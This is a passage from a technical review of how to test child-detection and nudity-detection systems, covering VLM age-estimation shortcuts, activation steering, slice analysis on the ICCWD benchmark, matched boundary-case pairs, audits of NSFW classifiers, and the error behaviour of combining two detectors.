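Imgrund and colleagues think Qwen 3.5 takes the shortcut on both groups of faces, so the subtraction removes the effect it was supposed to measure.

Suppose the shortcut changes D by r years whenever the model takes it, and the model takes it on a share p of the recognised faces and a share q of the random ones. If everything else cancels, then:

estimated effect = (p − q) × r

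With r = 5, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the estimate is 1.5 years. If p and q are both 0.4, the estimate is zero, although the shortcut changes the average result by two years in each group.

Any measure that subtracts a control group can be wrong if the control group also shows the effect being measured. If a tester compares a child detector's scores in rooms with and without toys, but the rooms without toys have cartoon wallpaper, a difference of zero may only mean that the toys and the wallpaper both raise the scores. This usually makes the estimate too small, so the figures for Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Flash may be too low.

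The subtraction can also falsely suggest recognition, because celebrity portraits often have professional lighting and make-up, which may affect MiVOLO and the VLM differently. A study of buildings shows why the second model matters. Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models when buildings were constructed in *Beyond Memorization*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was within five years for 58 per cent of the most famous buildings and 24 per cent of the most obscure. ConvNeXt, an ordinary image network trained for the task, did slightly worse on the famous buildings (13 per cent) than on the obscure ones (17 per cent), so the famous ones were not simply easier to date.

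A tester should therefore publish both values of D, not just the difference between them. A control group of people who can't have been in the model's training data also helps, although the model may still misidentify them as celebrities.

### Stable answers and two-peaked errors

A VLM that recalls a person's age should give the same answer when noise is added to the picture, as long as it can still recognise the person. An estimate based on the face should be less stable, because noise hides wrinkles and skin texture. Imgrund and colleagues added noise and other disturbances to pictures and found that VLMs' answers were unusually stable for celebrities. Since celebrity photographs dominate the popular age benchmarks, a robustness test on those benchmarks would overstate how well VLMs cope with other people's faces.

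For comparison, the team used FG-Net and about 200 new pictures from drone videos uploaded after the VLMs' training data ended. Only two of the new pictures showed someone estimated to be between 13 and 20, so they provide almost no evidence about ages near 18.

The models' age errors had two peaks for people they couldn't know. A model that always judges the face would normally produce one cluster of errors. We would expect a second cluster if the model sometimes mistook the person for a celebrity and reported the celebrity's age. A mixture of easy and hard pictures could also produce two peaks, so this evidence is weaker on its own.

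Research on other tasks makes the explanation more plausible. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to match pictures of the same face. Qwen3-VL 8B was right 83.9 per cent of the time for celebrities it could name and 65.7 per cent for invented people. The same image generator produced the test pictures of both groups, so differences in image quality are unlikely to explain the gap. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other people.

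VLMs can also answer from memory when the picture plainly shows something else. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 VLMs on counting the parts of familiar things. Their accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on pictures edited to show an unusual number, and most of the wrong answers on the edited pictures gave the usual number. People made few mistakes on either set. The models relied more on the picture when the prompt included a warning that the count might be unusual. For age, Imgrund and colleagues tried several prompts telling the VLM to ignore who the person was, but none changed its answers.

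### Activation steering as a test and a repair

Since prompts didn't work, Imgrund and colleagues changed the models' activations. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt in the first half of the network's layers, where earlier research had found that a model represents the task it is performing. They averaged these over pictures of people the VLM knew (t_known) and people it didn't (t_unknown). The difference between the averages is in effect a concept activation vector, and during age estimation they moved the activations t along it:

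new t = t + 3 × (t_unknown − t_known)

The factor of 3 was chosen by hand, using separate pictures. If the direction represents the identity shortcut, moving along it should make the model treat everyone as a stranger.

The same averages can show when a model is recognising the person instead of judging age. Imgrund and colleagues flagged a picture if its activations were typical of known people and untypical of unknown ones. The table gives the mean absolute errors in years and the share of FG-Net pictures flagged.

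| Model | AgeDB, normal | AgeDB, steered | FG-Net, normal | FG-Net, steered | FG-Net pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 | 7.0% |
| QwenVL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 | 1.2% |

Steering reduced the error by 10.8 per cent on average and 25.4 per cent at most. On AgeDB, it helped more with people the model had identified correctly than with those it had misidentified. On FG-Net, it made the two peaks in the errors less pronounced. Both results fit the idea that steering suppresses recognition. In the drone pictures, the test flagged 18 per cent for Qwen 3.5, the highest share of the five models, which supports the explanation of its zero.

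The last column is harder to reconcile with that idea, because Gemma 3 improved most on FG-Net, where the test flagged no pictures for this model. Either the test misses many uses of the shortcut, or steering improves the estimates in some other way. For example, pictures of well-known people may be sharper or more recent than the rest, in which case the direction partly represents image quality. Steering could also correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low. Comparing the average signed error before and after steering would help check for this.

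A change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the named concept caused it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this in a language model, using a direction meant to make the model less likely to give in to a user's false opinion. The paper compared this direction with random ones, scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. On average, the random directions had 26.5 per cent of the real direction's effect. Reversing the real direction almost exactly reversed the effect, which is better evidence that the direction itself mattered.

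Luo and colleagues also built 320 control directions by randomly swapping which example in each original pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the real direction, but all four pointed largely the same way as it did. As with Qwen 3.5, the control still contained some of what it was supposed to exclude.

The 26.5 per cent may not apply to age estimation, but the same controls would. A tester should steer the VLM in random directions at the same strength, which should reduce the error much less. Steering in reverse should make the model rely more on remembered ages, so its estimates for photos of the same celebrity at 20 and at 50 should move closer together.

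Repairing a model by steering adds almost no computing time, but outsiders can't steer closed models such as Gemini or run concept tests on them. Steering also leaves average errors of five years or more, far too large to separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

### Do famous faces explain the VLMs' lead?

VLMs now do better on age benchmarks than most specialised age estimators. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 VLMs with 22 specialised models on 1,100 pictures from eight datasets. The VLMs took 12 of the top 13 places, and their average error was 5.65 years, against 9.88 for the specialised models. Gemini 3 Flash came first with an error of 4.32 years, and the best specialised model, MiVOLO, came third with 5.10.

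Three of the datasets (IMDB-WIKI, CACD and AgeDB) consist mainly of celebrities, and they supplied 600 of the pictures. Ren and colleagues suggest that VLMs may "cheat" by linking a person's identity to known biographical facts. If recognition explains the lead, the lead should be larger on those three datasets than on the other five. The table averages the published errors for each group of datasets, giving every dataset equal weight.

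| Model | Three celebrity datasets | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.81 | 4.03 |
| Average of the 12 VLMs | 6.34 | 5.23 |
| MiVOLO | 5.28 | 4.99 |
| Herosan-Age, the second-best specialised model | 7.65 | 6.46 |

If VLMs did better because they recognised celebrities, their lead should be larger on the celebrity datasets. Gemini 3 Flash instead leads MiVOLO by 0.5 years on those datasets and by 1.0 on the others. The average VLM leads Herosan-Age by about the same amount on both (1.3 and 1.2 years). Most datasets contributed only 100 pictures, so small differences between these leads may be due to chance. Still, recognising famous faces doesn't appear to account for much of the VLMs' advantage.

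The reason seems to be that recalling a celebrity's age hurt most of the models more than it helped. Unlike a building's construction date, a person's age depends on when the photograph was taken. Four of the five models became more accurate on AgeDB when steering suppressed the shortcut. The exception was Gemma 4, the most accurate of the five, which became slightly worse. Perhaps better models can also work out when a picture was taken, in which case recognition could inflate their scores more.

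VLMs also estimate age well for people who aren't famous. *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors of 3.40 years for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.73 for GPT-4o on FG-Net. That collection has been public for many years and includes the person's age in each file name, so some of the answers could have been in the models' training data.

In 2024, Kuprashevich and colleagues, who include MiVOLO's developers, chose not to test ChatGPT on celebrity pictures from IMDB because it might recognise the people. On 3,062 pictures from another collection, GPT-4o had an average error of 4.07 years and MiVOLO 4.33. With the faces hidden, the errors rose to 5.73 and 7.19 years, so GPT-4o's lead grew from about 0.3 to 1.5 years. GPT-4o's use of bodies, clothes and other context can explain the larger lead, whereas face recognition can't easily do so. Ren and colleagues likewise suggest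 that VLMs benefit from knowing that a school uniform implies a young person. So a VLM that never recognised anyone could still rely on contextual shortcuts when detecting children.

The lead is also much smaller at the boundary that matters for this task, between minors and adults. Gemini 3 Flash judged 20 of the benchmark's 104 minors to be adults (19.2 per cent), compared with 22 (21.2 per cent) for MiVOLO.

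## Error rates on subsets of benchmark images

Most of the 20 minors whom Gemini 3 Flash judged to be adults may have shared a trait, such as being 16 or 17 or having a partly covered face. An overall error rate can't show this, but separate error rates for subsets of the test images can. This method, called slice analysis, needs only the detector's decisions and extra labels for the images, so outsiders can use it on commercial software whose activations they can't see.

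### Choosing slices in advance

The tester first lists properties that might affect the detector's accuracy, such as the person's age group, the setting, how much of the face is visible, and whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. People then label every test image for each property without seeing the detector's decisions. The tester calculates the true positive rate for each subset of images with children and the false positive rate for each subset without them.

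Looking only at the errors is misleading. If a test set has 900 children indoors and 600 outdoors, and a detector misses 60 of those indoors and 40 of those outdoors, it misses 6.7 per cent of each group. It might still seem worse indoors, because 60 of the 100 missed children were there.

The tester should choose the subsets before seeing any results. Someone who tests 20 subsets at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the detector works equally well on all of them.

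To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two slices with TPRs p₁ and p₂, each slice needs about n images of children:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a fall from 85 to 75 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 images per slice. Detecting a fall to 80 per cent would take about 900 images per slice, and detecting a fall to 65 per cent would take about 70. Testing all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no properties for a ten-point fall would take at least 8,000 images of children.

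### The ICCWD benchmark

Kireev and colleagues built a test set, the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD), because the earlier public collections they found for this task had no captions and contained only pictures with faces. They started with about 2.3 million captioned web images, kept the 951,217 in which object-detection software found a person, and drew 10,000 at random. The test set therefore omits children the software overlooked, which may make detectors look slightly better than they are.

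Two of the researchers labelled all 10,000 images. They chose "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in the picture was under 18, judging apparent age from the picture alone. They discussed their disagreements and resolved them for all but the 63 images mentioned earlier.

Their reported agreement, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, is far higher than that of the coders in the British police study, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. But 63 disagreements in 10,000 images would produce a kappa of 0.98, so the figure apparently describes agreement after discussion rather than how often two people would agree independently.

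The earlier example's figures for Amazon Rekognition, a TPR of 64.1 per cent and an FPR of 5.1 per cent under the bottom-of-the-range rule, come from this test. Rekognition missed 601 images of children. In about 260 of them, or 15.5 per cent of all the images of children, it detected no face. In the examples that Kireev and colleagues show, the child's face is hidden or only partly visible. They also found misses where the face was very small or the child was drawn. In the other 340 or so missed images, Rekognition detected at least one face but classified everyone it detected as an adult. Some of those faces may belong to a parent beside a child whose own face is hidden, so hidden faces could explain more than 260 of the misses.

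The true positive rate does not exceed 84.5 per cent, even with the most inclusive age rule, because no face is detected in some pictures. The false positive rate under that rule is 72.1 per cent.

Captions can help with these images. DeepSeek-V3, a language model given only the captions, detected 45.9 per cent of the images of children, with an FPR of 3.3 per cent. It wrongly flagged a caption about a loft with "twins", which probably meant beds. Flagging an image when either system did so raised the TPR to 75.3 per cent and the FPR to 8.2 per cent. In most of the images that both systems missed, the face was hidden or the age estimate was wrong, and the caption didn't mention a child.

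ICCWD has no labels for setting, age group or face visibility, so its users would have to add them. But the published percentages are enough to calculate Rekognition's TPR on four slices:

| Images of children | Number | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition finds at least one face | 1,415 | 76% |
| Rekognition finds no face | 260 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 detects a child from the caption | 769 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 does not | 906 | 54% |

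Rekognition does not use the captions, but its TPR is 22 points higher on pictures whose captions reveal a child. This is probably because people mention a child when the child is the main subject, and main subjects usually face the camera. A test set containing only pictures with such captions would have overstated Rekognition's TPR by about 12 points.

### Comparing more than 20 methods

In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues published a comparison of more than 20 detection methods on ICCWD and on a second set of 2,000 images. They labelled the second set by the same rules and found 237 images with a child. The table shows results for four of the methods. Rekognition's ICCWD figures come from the earlier study.

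| Method | ICCWD: TPR | ICCWD: FPR | Second set: TPR | Second set: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Rekognition, midpoint rule | 61.0% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA, pictures only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA with captions, plus keyword search | 93.9% | 35.0% | 87.3% | 18.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 does better here than in the earlier study because Creţu and colleagues gave it a definition of "child" and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering.

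Rekognition is far behind LLaVA on ICCWD but slightly ahead on the second set. The second set comes from LAION-Face, which includes only pictures in which software had found a human face. This removes most of the images on which a face-based detector must fail. The sets differ in other ways too, so face selection may not explain the whole 25-point rise. The reversal also depends on a difference of 14 images among the 237 images of children, which are too few to fill one slice of 250.

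The highest TPR in the table, 93.9 per cent, is also partly due to indiscriminate flagging. LLaVA with access to the captions had a TPR of 89.8 per cent and an FPR of 13.0 per cent. The keyword search then flagged any caption containing one of 556 terms, even inside a longer word, such as "brat" in "celebration". This added 4.1 points to the TPR and 22 to the FPR. Flagging the remaining images at random, at the same rate as the search flagged those without children, would have added about 2.6 points to the TPR. Matching only whole words works better. In a version of LLaVA built on the language model Vicuna, it reduced the FPR from 32.4 to 15.6 per cent and lowered the TPR by only two points.

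LLaVA's developers had trained it on 1,983 of the ICCWD images, though not to detect children. When Creţu and colleagues removed those images from the test, TPRs changed by no more than two or three points and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### The 99 per cent result

*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher TPR for LLaVA, 99.0 per cent, with an FPR of 24.4 per cent. The researchers used pictures from public Instagram profiles in Brazil. They searched the accompanying text for keywords on nine themes, such as childhood, family, school, beach and work, and sampled 500 pictures per theme. From these 4,500 they picked 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 without children, some of them chosen to confuse the models.

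Creţu and colleagues object that selecting children by caption keywords and leaving out fictional children makes the task easier. The keywords also covered subjects such as work and university, so choosing identifiable children may have mattered more than the keywords. Both steps favour children who are easy to see and whose surroundings match people's expectations.

Such a selection can hide a shortcut. Suppose a detector finds 98 per cent of children in childish settings but only 60 per cent of those in other settings. If the two kinds of setting are equally common, its TPR is 79 per cent. If 95 per cent of the selected children are in childish settings, the TPR rises to 96 per cent. In a set of 701 children, only about 35 would then be in other settings, too few to measure the weakness well.

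The labels can also hide a detector's reliance on a shortcut. Caetano and colleagues used captions and written descriptions to decide whether teenagers were minors. For example, they labelled uniformed students in a college's advertisement as children because of the context. A detector that responds to uniforms would match that label whether or not it could estimate the students' ages. Using the text is still reasonable when it supplies facts that the picture lacks, such as a school year.

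The 99.0 per cent is also the highest of 72 results on the same 701 pictures, from 24 model configurations with three prompts each. Several others reached 98.9 per cent, each missing one more child. The researchers also developed the best-scoring prompt on these pictures, so its result may partly reflect chance.

On 100,000 pictures from Open Images, the same model and prompt had a TPR of 71.7 per cent and an FPR of 16.2 per cent. The 27-point fall in TPR isn't a fair measure of the selection effect, because Caetano and colleagues found many adult women labelled "girl" in Open Images, and children with no child label. Their prompt also told the model to ignore children whose faces weren't visible, so it missed some children because it followed the instructions.

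A comparison with ICCWD is more informative. A seven-billion-parameter LLaVA built on Vicuna reached about 98 per cent on the Instagram pictures when the prompt simply asked whether there were children in the picture. Creţu and colleagues asked a LLaVA of the same size and base model much the same question, and it reached 90.0 per cent on ICCWD. Drawings and partly visible bodies probably account for some of the eight-point difference.

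### Finding slices automatically

Slices chosen in advance can reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to look for. Slice discovery methods instead search the results for groups of similar images on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known early method of this kind, which works in three steps.

First, Domino uses a model such as CLIP to convert each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, so a photograph of a child at a desk lies near the phrase "child at a desk".

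Second, it divides the images into slices that are similar in content and in the kind of error. It treats every image as belonging to one of several unknown slices, and chooses the slices that maximise the likelihood of the data. For one image, the likelihood is

Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding | j) × P(true label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

The embeddings in each slice follow a normal distribution. The last two factors favour slices in which most images have the same true label and the same prediction, such as images of children that the detector missed. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error relative to the content of the images.

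Third, Domino names each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. For a slice of children the detector missed, this removes what all pictures of children have in common. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains, perhaps "office" or "winter coat".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, including photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Domino found the slice in 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs in which the label was correlated with something else, which is how shortcuts arise, its first choice of name for the slice was correct 41 per cent of the time. But simply sorting the images into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections found these slices better than Domino's clustering did. This is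 probably because a model that relies heavily on a shortcut makes most of its errors on pictures that break the correlation, so the errors already form a slice. Looking through a child detector's misses and false alarms is therefore a sensible first step before trying anything more elaborate.

Some newer methods add checks. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, finds matching cases with vision-language models, and tests statistically whether errors follow the proposed pattern. It applies to systems that locate or outline objects. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a slice, but its experiments concern toxic text rather than images.

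*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that names chosen by an outside model can misidentify the cause of the errors. For one group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, Domino's terms included "man". CB-SLICE instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by their scores on those concepts, and names each group after the concepts that define it.

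In a test on bird images, 70 to 76 per cent of the images in CB-SLICE's best-matching slices belonged to the true weak groups, compared with 17 to 24 per cent for Domino on the same models. However, CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and concept labels. A tester who trained such a model to study a commercial child detector would be explaining the new model's errors, which may differ from the detector's.

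### Can people use the slices?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computing students to interpret slices from an object-recognition model. For each slice, a student looked at 20 pictures and described a group on which the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected pictures that matched the description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object.

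The students' descriptions were correct for 73 per cent of the slices from Domino, 49 per cent of those from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35 per cent of random collections of errors. These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough pictures. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it matched most of the pictures in a slice. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the images in a group that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. For example, if a child detector missed 20 children in winter coats and found 500 others in winter coats, a slice might contain all 20 it missed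 but few of the 500 it found.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Anyone who uses slice discovery on a child detector should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it by measuring the TPR on new pictures that match it.

### What a weak slice leaves open

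Even a confirmed weak slice shows only where a detector fails, not which cue caused the failures. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of children under 13 and 50 per cent of older teenagers, whatever the setting. If 90 per cent of the minors photographed in playrooms are under 13, but only 20 per cent of those in offices are, its TPR is about 91 per cent in playrooms and 59 per cent in offices. The difference in ages accounts for this entire gap, even though it looks as if the detector relies on the room.

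Dividing each setting by age would reveal this, but other differences may remain. For example, children in offices may be further from the camera or more often turned away from it. Matching the subsets on every such property soon leaves too few images in each.

The background explains only part of the classifier's errors on the bird pictures. The classifier had learned from pictures in which water birds usually appeared in front of water, so it was known to do worse on land birds in front of water. Yet it classified about 80 per cent of these correctly. Konforti and colleagues traced one group of errors to the background combined with a wrong estimate of the bird's size. About 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the classifier was more likely to label a land bird as a water bird if it mistook it for a medium-sized one.

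One of LLaVA's false alarms on the Instagram pictures was a photo of a woman holding two dolls. Caetano and colleagues think the model associated dolls with children, which would be a contextual shortcut. But it may have mistaken the dolls for children, or classified the woman as under 18. Testing LLaVA on edited copies with faceless toys or potted plants in place of the dolls would help distinguish these explanations.

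## Boundary cases for child and nudity detectors

The photograph of a woman holding two dolls, which LLaVA wrongly flagged, is a boundary case because it contains something that usually accompanies children, but no child. A tester learns more from such pictures than from ordinary ones. In the toy example, only 50 of the 1,000 images show an adult with toys or a child without them, so a random sample of 200 would include about ten. If the tester instead collects 200 images of these two kinds, all 200 can help to show which cue a detector uses.

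A picture can also be a boundary case because the intended feature is weak, as in a portrait of a 17-year-old. An error there may only mean that the face was hard to judge, but that would not explain why a detector flags a 40-year-old holding dolls. The tester should report the two groups separately.

### Matched pairs for child detectors

If a child detector flags a short woman in a doorway, it may have responded to her height, her face or something else in the picture. Testing it on a picture of a taller woman who looks the same age, in the same doorway, helps separate these explanations. The table gives a possible set of pairs.

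| Boundary case | Matched picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 25 who looks 17 | Woman of 25 who looks 25 | Both "adult" by record, different by appearance |
| Boy of 16 who looks 20 | Boy of 16 who looks 16 | Both "child" by record, different by appearance |
| Adult of short stature in a doorway | Adult of average height in the same doorway | Both "adult" |
| Adult in a school-style blazer at a concert | The same adult in a plain jacket at the concert | Both "adult" |
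| Child at a desk in an office | The same child at a desk in a classroom | Both "child" |
| Doll, statue or cartoon of a child | The same kind of figure showing an adult | Depends on the policy |

Scoring each pair as a unit makes the test stricter, because a detector that guesses at random gets about half the pictures right but only a quarter of the pairs.

Short adults vary in their bodily proportions, so the tester should report results for those with dwarfism separately. The tester also has to decide in advance how the detector should classify dolls, statues and drawings. Figures of adults are a useful control whatever the tester decides. If a child detector flags a toy soldier as readily as a baby doll, it is probably responding to toys rather than to the figure's age.

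### Lawful pictures for nudity detectors

Early nudity detectors counted skin-coloured pixels. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, explain that this is unreliable because a close-up of a face or hand contains a lot of skin, and many objects have similar colours. *Content-Based Filtering for Video Sharing Social Networks* (2011) mentions false alarms on beach scenes and sports. Researchers began to include such cases in test sets. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) used a collection of 400 pornographic and 400 non-pornographic videos. Half of the non-pornographic videos were chosen at random, and the rest came from searches for words such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming". Comparing the false alarms in these two halves shows how much harder bare skin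 makes the task.

Matched pairs can test narrower cues. A tester might pair a clinical photograph of a woman's chest with one of a man's, a breastfeeding mother with one bottle-feeding in the same chair, or a marble nude with a draped statue. A swimmer can pose by the pool in swimwear and then in a tracksuit. Comparing a beige sofa with a blue one tests whether the detector responds to skin colour alone.

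The correct answers depend on whether the policy bans nudity or pornography. A detector that flags the marble nude is right about nudity but wrong under a policy that exempts art. With a vision-language model, the operator can write the exemption into the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky, using rules for several kinds of harmful content. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, bringing it closer to the share human annotators flagged.

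### Audits of nudity detectors

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers that developers had used to filter datasets or generated images. The researchers treated all their test photographs as safe, so every flag counted as an error. The table shows the percentage flagged among 11,106 web photographs of women or men, and among the subset with age labels.

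| Classifier | Women | Men | Aged 0–14 | Aged 15–29 | Aged 30–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

The second classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. On photographs from COCO, the gap was smaller (5.1 against 0.8 per cent), and for CLIP-distance it almost disappeared. Comparing whole groups can't rule out that the women in the web collection wore more revealing clothes, but many of the flagged women were eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Heatmaps for the second classifier often centred on women's faces, in one case even though a man with much more bare skin stood beside the woman. CLIP-distance also flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

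The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) includes a more controlled comparison. One of its two reporters photographed himself and ran the pictures through Microsoft's moderation tool. The tool's score for "raciness" was below 22 per cent when he was bare-chested, 97 per cent when he put on a bra, and 99 per cent when the bra was next to him. The bra covered some of his skin when he wore it, so a nudity detector should have scored that picture lower than the bare-chested one. The test involved only one man, but it shows that a garment can affect the tool's score more than how much of the body is visible.

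The reporters also tested lawful medical pictures. Microsoft's tool classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82 per cent confidence, and Amazon's tool labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's tool also gave a score of 96 per cent to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14 per cent to one of two men in underwear. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women. The reporters published striking examples rather than error rates, so their findings and Microsoft's reply could both be correct.

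In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test using art. They obtained 143 works that social media platforms had censored, added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and counted all of them as safe. The table shows the percentage of these artworks that each of three classifiers flagged, along with its results on 3,043 pornographic pictures.

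| Classifier | Censored works | WikiArt nudes | Pornographic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it is more permissive but not necessarily better at telling the two apart. Boundary cases therefore need to be tested alongside clear positive cases. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones (8.3 against 5.5 per cent for NudeNet, and 7.7 against 4.5 per cent for Private Detector). OpenNSFW2 flagged both about equally often.

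Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further, with WikiArt nudes as safe examples and pornographic pictures as unsafe ones. All three then classified more than 95 per cent of new pictures from those two sources correctly. But they judged only about 60 per cent of the censored works safe, and Private Detector did much worse than before. Riccio and colleagues conclude that the picture alone may not contain enough information. The classifiers may also have learned to use style as a shortcut, because WikiArt consists largely of paintings and the pornographic pictures were presumably mostly photographs. That could lead them to misjudge many of the censored works, 67 per cent of which are photographs or photorealistic drawings.

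These biases also affect research that uses nudity detectors for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares how often a detector flagged generated pictures of women and of men, but acknowledges that the detector may flag women more readily.

### Combining a child detector with a nudity detector

One way to search for CSAM is to flag a picture only if a child detector and a nudity detector both flag it (a logical AND). Some tools combine more signals. Al-Nabki and colleagues describe 4NSEEK, a forensic tool that merges the results of several modules, including an age estimator and a pornography detector, into a score from 0 to 9. In July 2026, Thorn (2026) added separate classifiers for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content to its moderation software, to help staff decide which suspected files to review first.

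The appeal of an AND is that two small error rates seem to multiply into a tiny one. For pictures that show neither a child nor nudity, the rate of joint false alarms is

P(both flag) = P(child detector flags) × P(nudity detector flags, given that the child detector does)

If the errors are independent, the last term is the nudity detector's ordinary false positive rate. With rates of 5 and 4 per cent, the system would wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of these pictures, or 200 in 100,000.

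Suppose a young-looking face raises both scores. This is plausible because all three nudity classifiers in the audit by Leu and colleagues flagged people aged 15 to 29 more often than people aged 30 to 64. In the invented example below, all the pictures show clothed adults, and the errors are independent within each row.

| | Pictures | Child detector flags | Nudity detector flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
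| Young-looking adults | 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,200 | 704 |
| Other adults | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 36 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 740 |

The detectors still have error rates of 5 and 4 per cent, but they make 740 joint errors instead of 200, and 95 per cent of the 740 affect young-looking adults. The correlation between the detectors' errors is only 0.13, which a developer could easily dismiss.

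Real detectors can share errors much more often. All three classifiers in the art study flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, although independent errors at their published rates would produce only about seven such cases. One reason may be that NudeNet's early training used labels from a Yahoo classifier, and OpenNSFW2 is Yahoo's model. On the censored works, the three shared five false alarms, about as many as expected if their errors were independent, but they also all rated 55 works as safe, compared with an expected 38. These classifiers all have the same target, so a child detector and a nudity detector may share fewer errors.

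Combining the two detectors with an AND, which flags a picture only if both detectors do, multiplies their false-positive rates only when the picture shows neither a child nor nudity, even if their errors are independent. When the nudity detector correctly flags a picture of a nude adult, the result depends only on whether the child detector makes an error. When the child detector correctly flags an ordinary picture of a child, the result depends only on whether the nudity detector makes an error. If a child detector finds 90 per cent of children and the nudity detector wrongly flags 9.1 per cent of ordinary pictures of them, as CLIP-distance did, an AND would flag about 820 of 10,000 such pictures. These errors can lead to wrongful reports of family photographs. An AND can also fail when both detectors are correct, for example on a photograph of a school class in front of a classical nude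 statue.

The AND rule can also miss more pictures than either detector alone. If each detector finds 90 per cent of the pictures it should, the rule finds 81 per cent when their misses are independent, and up to 90 per cent when they miss the same pictures. A shared cue can therefore raise both the combined true positive rate and the combined false positive rate.

A developer can measure joint false alarms directly by running both detectors on the same lawful pictures. If the detectors never flag the same picture in a random sample of 3,000, the true rate of joint false alarms is probably below 0.1 per cent for that source (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The developer should repeat the test on pictures of young-looking adults.

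### What a filter removes along with children

Creţu and colleagues examined what else an image generator loses when a child detector filters its training data. They trained generators on the CC3M and LAION-Face datasets, with and without the pictures the detector flagged. They prompted each generator 50 times for "playground", "woman" and "mother", and asked people to judge the results.

After filtering, the LAION-Face generator was significantly worse at drawing playgrounds, but the CC3M generator was not. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a detected face, so most of its playgrounds probably had children in them. In CC3M, 58 per cent of the pictures show no people, so the filtered data may still have had enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

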